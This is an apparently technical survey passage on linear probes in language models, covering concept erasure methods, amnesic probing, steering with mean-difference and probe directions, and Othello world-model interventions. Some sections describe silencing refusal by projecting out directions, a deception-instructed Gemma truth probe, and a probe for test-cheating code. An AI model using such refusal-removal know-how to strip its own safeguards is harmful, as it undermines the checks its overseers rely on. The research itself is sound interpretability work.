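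As the ridge penalty λ grew in Llama-2-7B, the probe first turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. With a very large λ, the weights are proportional to the covariances with the target, and chance covariances are largest on the axes where activations vary most. The top principal axis has a variance of 25,570, so chance alone would give it a covariance of about 1.8 with a target of variance 1. The covariance vector, which is the pattern estimated from a sample, is therefore most exposed to noise on high-variance axes, whereas least squares inflates noise on low-variance ones. This would also explain why the ridge probe didn't turn away again in the toy model, where Emneby and colleagues used every possible sequence and so had no sampling noise.

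For the same reason, ridge regression doesn't just find high-variance directions. In Llama-2-7B, the variance along the selected probe's direction was only 3.8, and the probe put little weight on the top axis.

In these experiments, "inert" means that natural variation along w hardly affects the output. That is what matters for whether the network uses the direction, but the results don't rule out an effect from a much larger push. A swap can't exceed the natural difference between two activations, and in Llama-2-7B the standard deviation along the least-squares direction was about a twentieth of that along the DAS direction, so the swaps along it were much smaller. The edits in the toy model's test were also small, because a probe with large weights needs only a tiny edit to change its reading.

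Emneby and colleagues also tested whether axes that have no effect individually might have one together. In Llama-2-7B, they ran DAS within the 100 axes with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction that changed the output. These axes accounted for only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search left out most of the vector. In the toy model, a single axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the squared weight. Variation that small is probably rounding error, which makes the toy model's 89.8 degrees an extreme case of what unpenalised least squares can do.

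The study covers regression probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. It also tests only one attribute in one language model. All results except the held-out losses come from the data used for fitting, so the DAS and ridge results may be somewhat optimistic. The theory proves that least squares tends to inflate weights on quiet axes, but it doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the direction a network uses. Choosing λ by intervention also requires running the causal test anyway. Still, the experiments give a good reason not to treat the weights of an unpenalised regression probe as the direction the network uses, however well the probe predicts.

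### What an angle between directions depends on

All these angles also depend on the units of the activations. Suppose we multiply h₂ by 10 in the two-entry example and divide the next layer's weights on it by 10. The network computes the same outputs. But now h₂ = d, so the perfect filter is (1, −1), and its angle to the pattern (1, 0) is 45 degrees instead of 84. If we multiply h₂ by 100, the angle falls to 6 degrees.

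The probe's weight vector w is a filter, a rule for turning an activation into a number, which is a different kind of object from a pattern, a displacement of the activation. When the units change, filters and patterns transform in opposite ways, so the filter still assigns the same number to any given displacement. Researchers treat w as a displacement when they add it to an activation or measure its angle to a pattern. Doing so requires choosing an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. They usually choose the ordinary dot product in whatever coordinates the network uses.

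Park and colleagues show that a language model's training objective doesn't determine the angles between the word vectors in its output layer. The model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is a vector for the word. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ. This leaves the dot products and probabilities unchanged, but the angles between word vectors can change. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for every choice of A.

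Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently of each other are perpendicular, and they call such an inner product causal. Language and gender can vary independently, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The changes English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't undergo both at once.

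For example, suppose (1, 0) measures gender and (1, 1) measures language. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the gender reading by 1, but it also raises the language reading by 1. To change gender alone, we have to add a vector perpendicular to (1, 1), such as (1, −1). So the vector that measures gender and the one that changes it are 45 degrees apart under the ordinary dot product. A causal inner product replaces u·v with uᵀMv, where in this case

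M = [1 −1; −1 2]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Under this product, the two measuring vectors are perpendicular, because (1, 0)M(1, 1)ᵀ = 0. M also converts each measuring vector into the vector that changes its concept: M(1, 0)ᵀ is (1, −1), and M(1, 1)ᵀ is (0, 1), which changes language without changing gender.

In a real model, nobody can list enough concepts to work out M this way. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are statistically independent. This narrows the options to a family of inner products, from which they choose M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. They have no principle for preferring it to the others in the family. Haufe and colleagues also multiply a measuring vector by a matrix to get a direction of change, but they use the covariance matrix of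 the activations.

In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts they tested were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as pairs of languages. They then multiplied the male-to-female measuring vector by M and added the result to the final activation for "Long live the". As they added more of this vector, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Across their test prompts, the same edit raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, so it changed gender without changing capitalisation.

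Park and colleagues compute their measuring vectors from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", not from labelled texts. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could partly detect whether a text is about men, while the difference between matched words would not pick up that correlation. But the method relies on word vectors that the model uses only at its output. Park and colleagues leave open how to choose an inner product for intermediate layers, where researchers train most probes.

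## Testing use by removing a direction

If a network uses a feature for some behaviour, removing the feature from its activations should change that behaviour. In the simplest version of this test, the researcher ablates the direction of the probe's weight vector w and runs the later layers on the edited activations. The probe then gives every input the same score, but a new probe trained on the edited activations may still detect the concept. Unchanged behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, unless the researcher has checked that the concept is gone.

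### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repeating the edit. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until no new probe beats guessing the most common class. (A probe's nullspace is the set of activations for which w·h is zero.) They tested it on word vectors for words with male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

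INLP needs many rounds because w usually points in a different direction from δ, the difference between the class averages. If the cosine between w and δ is c, removing w leaves √(1 − c²) of δ's length. At a cosine of 0.30, typical of the Llama 3.1 8B probes in the previous section, 95% remains.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for successful removal. No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises. With a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class average never increases a linear probe's average loss. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all activations identical, so the probe can only make a constant guess.

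With two classes, removing δ itself therefore does in one step what INLP approaches over many. This is mean projection, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to the rest of the word vectors. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For two classes its formula reduces to

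h − δ × w·(h − μ)/(w·δ), with w = C⁻¹δ

where μ is the average activation and C the covariance matrix. In the terms of the previous section, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern:

| Method | Measures the concept along | Subtracts along |
|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | The probe's weight vector | The probe's weight vector |
| Mean projection | The mean difference | The mean difference |
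| LEACE | The best linear filter | The mean difference |

In the earlier two-entry example, LEACE would subtract exactly z and leave the distractor unchanged. If activations are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, the filter and pattern point in the same direction, and LEACE simply removes the mean-difference direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the averages. It also covers loss but not ranking. If three examples from one class score 2, −1 and −1 and three from the other all score 0, the averages are equal, but the second class ranks higher in two thirds of the pairs with one example from each class. Finally, the guarantee covers only linear probes. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of INLP, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear too,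 so they may be able to use information that a linear eraser leaves behind.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find by removing them. They used INLP to remove each of six linguistic properties that linear probes could read from BERT's final activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input in this experiment. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

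| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
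| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of about 0.09). This is weak evidence on its own, because with only six points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, since a probe reads them far more accurately than chance, yet removing them did no harm. This result applies only to the final activations. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, BERT's accuracy dropped, though only slightly for phrase starts.

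The part-of-speech result is also convincing because BERT's errors followed the pattern one would expect from losing that information, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. With the word hidden, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, its noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

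The size of the effect is much less certain. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and random removal on that scale did nearly as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. They removed 240 to 779 directions with INLP and 12 to 45 with LEACE, and measured BERT's word accuracy:

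| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions hurt performance more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used them. LEACE and mean projection did give such evidence. But the apparent importance of coarse part of speech fell from 32 points in Elazar and colleagues' experiment to 4, so BERT still seems to use this property, though far less than that experiment suggested.

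Elazar and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave BERT the removed labels back and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the drop. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97%, higher than before the edit, so the retraining must have done more than undo the edit. For dependencies, it reached only 74%, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other information.

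### Removing a correlate by mistake

Removing fewer directions does less general damage, but even a single direction can be the wrong one. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a maximum-margin probe can put weight on features that are merely correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly.

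Suppose an activation's first entry encodes gender, positive for men and negative for women. It is ±3 when the text makes gender clear and ±1 when the text only hints at it. The second entry is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. The examples with clear gender include surgeons and nurses of both genders, but in the rest, all the men are surgeons and all the women are nurses. Although the sign of the first entry is enough to identify gender, the maximum-margin probe weights both entries equally, because this increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest example from 1 to about 1.4.

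Now take a classifier that reads only the second entry, so it predicts profession without using gender at all. Removing the gender probe's direction, (1, 1), has these effects:

| Example | Before | After | Predicted profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon, gender hinted at | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Surgeon becomes undecided |
| Male surgeon, gender clear | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | Surgeon becomes nurse |
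| Male nurse, gender clear | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | Still nurse |

The results for women mirror these, so wherever gender is clear, the classifier now calls every man a nurse and every woman a surgeon. The edit made it depend entirely on gender, but a researcher who saw the drop in accuracy would conclude that it had used gender all along. Removing a random direction for comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction would barely change the profession entry.

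Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, then applied INLP to remove it. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and its unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the concept and the task were correlated in INLP's training data, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping INLP early didn't help. On synthetic data where the concept and task labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept moved the edited classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points at the round where its accuracy began to fall.

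LEACE doesn't escape this objection, because the mean difference for gender also contains profession whenever the two go together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no linear eraser can avoid the problem. Suppose that, after erasure, men and women have the same average activation among surgeons and also among nurses. The overall difference between men and women is then

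(share of surgeons among men − share among women) × (surgeons' average − nurses' average)

Suppose a dataset has two professions, and one is more common among men than among women. If men and women with the same job have the same average representation, any difference between the two professions' averages also creates a gap between the overall averages for men and women. Complete linear erasure of gender requires that gap to be zero, so the professions' averages must be equal, and then no linear probe can read profession. An eraser that equalises the overall averages for men and women must therefore either destroy the linear signal for profession or leave gender readable among people with the same job. If behaviour changes after erasure, the loss of profession information could be the reason, and if it doesn't, the network could be using the gender information that remains.

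When researchers know the correlate and have labels for it, they can choose which of these problems to accept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) derives a projection that erases one concept while exactly preserving the activations' covariance with a second label. He and colleagues' theorem implies that if the projection erases gender and preserves profession, it must leave gender readable within professions. Their own method instead removes the gender difference within each profession, so profession still gives some information about gender. They designed it for privacy, but it also suits a test of use, because it removes only what the activations reveal about gender beyond what profession implies. Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested training each round of INLP on examples from a single profession, for a similar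 reason.

None of this helps with correlates that nobody has labelled, but researchers can measure the damage to known ones. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, train separate "validation probes" on data in which the concept and its correlate are independent, and apply them to the edited activations. They call a removal complete if the probe for the concept gives every answer equal probability, and selective if the probe for the correlate gives the same answers as before. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity.) For a yes/no concept, a validation probe that still gives probabilities of 70% and 30% is 20 points from an even split, out of a possible 50, so completeness is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6.

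Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The two removal methods they tried, INLP and a related one, did worse overall at every layer than edits that replaced the concept's value with another. They didn't test LEACE, so the result doesn't show that every removal method is this unreliable.

### Taking a truth probe apart

*Decodability is Not Causality* removes parts of a probe's direction to find which ones affect the model's behaviour. The probe reads truth from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and its training data included negated statements. The model was instructed to be deceptive, then answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. The study uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction d and a strength f that varies with the input.

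The study ranked the features by how closely each direction d aligns with the probe's weight vector, and then by how much a small change in f shifts the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it. The size of the edit doesn't explain the gap either. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 shared features, but removing them changed only half as many answers.

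Removing the 16 features at the top of the sensitivity ranking alone changed only 5% of answers, so selecting features by their effect on the output does not guarantee this result. Overlap with the probe also helped identify features that affect the answers. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the study chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour.

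Removing the shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. Of 800 answers, 86 switched from "True" to "False" and 4 switched the other way. The study interprets this imbalance as a sign that the shared features supply evidence for "True". Some of the imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so more answers could switch in that direction. Still, 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" ones.

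If the edit had only removed the model's information about truth, accuracy should have moved from 40% towards 50%, because answers unrelated to truth would be right half the time on an evenly balanced set. The edit may instead have pushed every answer towards "False". It set the features to zero, which removed their average contribution as well as the differences between statements. Replacing each feature with its average would separate these two effects. The experiment shows that the features influence the choice between two words, which is weaker than showing that the model uses them to determine what is true.

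These results all come from one model, layer and autoencoder. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of the signal from a second probe, which detects code written to cheat its tests, so removing the autoencoder's features could provide little evidence about that probe.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces which features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next word, and finds a sharper split between them. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The split was less clear for truthfulness, where removing probe-only features changed the next word in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing probe-only features didn't change the truthfulness score, so the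 features the method picked out don't explain that probe.

The next word is also a narrow measure of behaviour. When a text quotes an insult and then reports what a website did about it, the model may continue with "removed". An edit that leaves this word unchanged could still affect whether the model repeats the insult later or refuses a request. Removing the features that contributed to both the probe and the next word did change the next word in 38% of toxicity cases and 67% of truthfulness cases.

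### Directions that detect and steer but don't silence

In April 2026 an independent researcher compared three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it by subtracting a multiple of the direction, and silencing it by projecting the direction out. The experiments covered four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each direction came from either a mean difference or logistic regression. All of them steered, with larger doses having larger effects. The researcher also reports that all of them detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, although the detailed results give 0.49 for one, the mean difference for Mistral. Silencing was much less consistent:

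| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silences | Silences |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silences | No effect |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Moves the rate 3 points the wrong way | Silences |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Doesn't silence | Fails at three of four training checkpoints |

Logistic regression failed on sycophancy, as we would expect if w is a good filter that lies far from the pattern. The mean difference can fail for a different reason. If refused prompts are also longer or more formal than the others, δ includes length or formality, and removing δ may delete little else.

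To test this, the researcher removed the direction along which activations varied most within each class, then recomputed the mean difference. For Gemma 2, the new vector had a cosine of only 0.54 with the old one, and removing the new vector lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. For Llama 3's sycophancy direction, the cosine was 1, so the correction changed nothing. The researcher proposes using the corrected vector whenever the cosine is below 0.80. A direction that suppressed the behaviour existed in 17 of the 22 cases, and this rule found one in all 17. But the threshold was chosen using the same 22 cases, so the rule still needs to be tested on new models and behaviours.

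If removing a direction doesn't stop a behaviour, the model may still use the concept, and the direction may be the wrong one. Training a new probe on the edited activations takes little compute and helps check whether the concept is gone. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added this step to amnesic probing. After LEACE, probe accuracy for coarse part of speech fell from 92% to 26%, below the 32% from always guessing the most common class.

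### When later layers restore the concept

A concept removed completely at one layer may reappear in later layers. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible. New probes trained on the layers after it came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. INLP had removed only what a linear probe could read, and the later layers had made the property linearly readable again, presumably from nonlinear traces. If later layers restore a concept, removing it at one layer can leave behaviour unchanged even though the network depends on it. Redundant copies elsewhere in the network can also hide this dependence. Probes at later layers can reveal the restoration if they are trained on activations from the edited run.

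A more thorough remedy is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The researcher has to fit the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. INLP removes too much for this purpose, and applying it at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish. LEACE can erase an 18-class property, such as part of speech, by removing 17 dimensions per layer.

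In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech with LEACE raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on something LEACE removed. It is less clear how much of the increase is due to part of speech itself, because the loss also depends on the removal method. An older method that equalises the class averages but ignores correlations between the activation's entries raised the loss to 3.24, more than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

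In Pythia 6.9B, LEACE itself raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, above the 2.66 bits for token frequencies alone. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a language model worse than one that ignores context, so some of this increase must be general damage. Removing random directions raised the loss only to 0.66 bits, so that control didn't reveal the damage. The directions that carry part of speech probably carry other information too, and random directions mostly miss what a model depends on.

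## Testing use by adding or swapping a direction

Removing a direction can make a behaviour worse for many reasons unrelated to the concept. Adding or swapping a direction allows a stricter test, because the researcher can often predict exactly what the network should do when the feature's value changes.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

The strongest positive result comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the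 time. A second network, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, did almost as well (0.02%), so memorised games can't explain the low error rate.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while a small nonlinear probe was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes on the same network reach 99.6% accuracy if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and no linear score of those two variables can compute an exclusive-or.

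To test whether the network uses this board, both groups changed one square in the activations and compared the network's next predictions with the rules. If the altered board has N legal moves, the error is the number of legal moves missing from the network's top N predictions plus the number of illegal moves among them. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported the new board. Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. The average errors were:

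| Change to the board | No edit | Nonlinear probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This evidence is strong because the rules of Othello determine the right answer in advance. An edit that merely disrupted the network would make its moves worse, and would hardly ever produce exactly the legal moves for the intended board. Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal state to represent boards that no legal game can reach, where it couldn't use similar games from training. The average error still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

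Nanda and colleagues found further support in the network's weights, which they used to compute the vectors that first-layer attention writes to record that a square has been played. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the probe's "empty" directions was −0.86. The probe had therefore found nearly the same line that the network writes along, as the third premise requires.

Both groups repeated their edits at several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, presumably from activations at earlier moves that the edit hadn't changed. Later layers stopped restoring it as the edits continued. So if an edit at a single layer has no effect, the network may still use the board, because a later layer may have undone the edit.

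The network may also have other ways to find legal moves. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board still worked in those positions, with an average error of 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate together.

Whether a network uses the board also depends on its depth. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer version of the network. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) says that shallow versions fail to use the board causally. So a linear probe can succeed on two networks trained for the same task even when only one of them uses the information the probe finds.

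### From the best probe to the mean difference

In Othello the probe's own vectors steered well. In language models, the weight vector w and the mean difference δ often lie far apart, and the angle alone doesn't reveal which of them steers better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1

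Here Σ is the within-class covariance, as in Fisher's discriminant. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

A stronger push disturbs the model more, and that alone could make a direction seem to steer well. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences. They then compared the directions, each at the strength that produced the same small change.

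The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Probes were most accurate near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations.

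How much this matters depends on the concept and the text. In the main experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated it with the same text for both:

| Concept | Model | Effect at λ = τ relative to the mean difference | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
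| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the best sentiment probes moved to between 3τ and 32τ, so the last column understates how well those probes steer. Gemma's 1.30 arose mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. The mean difference is therefore a good default for steering, but not always the best. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference in the main experiment, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in two of the three models.

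A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along δ, a direction's effect is its cosine with δ times the strength that the limit on side effects allows. Near the best probes, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along δ. For truthfulness at λ = τ, this predicts 0.33 to 0.38 of the mean difference's effect, which is roughly right for Llama and Qwen but too low for Gemma.

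### Detecting invented entities

Even adding a mean difference can push a behaviour the wrong way if the labels describe something other than that behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet the model usually made up an answer about the invented entities. The mean difference between the groups separated them just as well, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often.

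Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a similar concept, "unknown", because they labelled questions by the model's answers. Most of their positive examples were questions on which the model said it didn't know, so the mean difference pointed towards abstaining. Galeone and colleagues instead labelled questions by whether the entity was real. The model usually answers questions about invented entities too, so moving an activation towards the average for those entities doesn't necessarily move it towards refusal.

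Galeone and colleagues also built two vectors from the model's output layer. Their detection vector is the average output vector of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "Paris". They built the refusal vector the same way, subtracting the average for words such as "Yes" from the average for words such as "cannot". The cosine between the two vectors was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They interpret this small but consistent value as a sign of the gap between detecting and acting.

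A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both vectors add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

They then rotated the detection vector 15 degrees towards the refusal vector and added the rotated vector during generation. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

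These gains are large, but they don't show that the rotation mattered. In a pilot with 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 times with no edit, 17 times with the unrotated detection vector and 18 times with the rotated one. On the harder questions, the only reported comparison is between the rotated vector and no edit. The mean difference that detected perfectly but lowered refusals is better evidence of a gap between detection and control.

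### Confining probes to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same vector can steer well in one context and fail in another. They represent a concept by a set of words, and let q be the total probability the model gives those words. For a small push, the change in q is approximately the product of three factors:

- **Capacity** is how unevenly the push changes the scores of the possible next words, measured as a standard deviation weighted by the words' probabilities. It is zero for a direction that later layers ignore.
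- **Responsiveness** is √(q(1 − q)), which is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain.
- **Alignment** is the correlation, with the same weights, between belonging to the concept's word set and having its score raised by the push.

Responsiveness falls from 0.5 when q is 0.5 to about 0.03 when q is 0.001, so the same push has about a sixteenth of the effect if the other factors are equal. If steering fails in a context where the concept's words are very unlikely, the failure is therefore weak evidence that later layers ignore the direction.

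Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for a concept also varied with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, so no fixed steering vector can be the best choice in every context.

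Capacity was concentrated in few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of several thousand. Shafran and Geva used this to build "causal probes". They found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept and layer, then trained a linear probe whose weight vector had to stay within their span. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering along the probe's vector improved by a median of 118% for Gemma-2-9B, 57% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it often worked as well as steering along the mean difference. As with the ridge penalties that Emneby and colleagues chose by intervention, giving up a little accuracy produced a more effective direction.

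A causal probe is also better evidence of use than an ordinary one, because it detects the concept using only directions that affect the output. But capacity includes changes to any words, even those unrelated to the concept. A causal probe could therefore combine one direction that varies with the concept but affects unrelated words and another that affects the concept's words but rarely varies.

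### Errors that steering doesn't correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these occasional errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. A separate probe distinguished the occasional errors from correct attempts with 81.5% accuracy.

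Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from errors, including adding the probe's weight vector and steering at several layers at once. On 1,273 test questions, none reliably improved accuracy. The steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the model's answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail. Steering along a direction shared by all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

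The model may still use the direction. Removing the mean difference for the occasional errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points, so the direction overlaps with something the model needs to answer well. But a signal that an attempt is going wrong may not contain information about which answer is right, so strengthening or weakening it may not correct the answer even if the model uses it. Much of the signal also arises too late. At the end of the question, before the model had begun to reason, the probe for occasional errors was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

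In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a much smaller model, a 3-million-parameter transformer that solves arithmetic puzzles by trying moves and backtracking. By the end of an attempt, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. But no direction consistently improved the model's reasoning, not even vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. A poor choice of probe therefore probably doesn't explain the failure.

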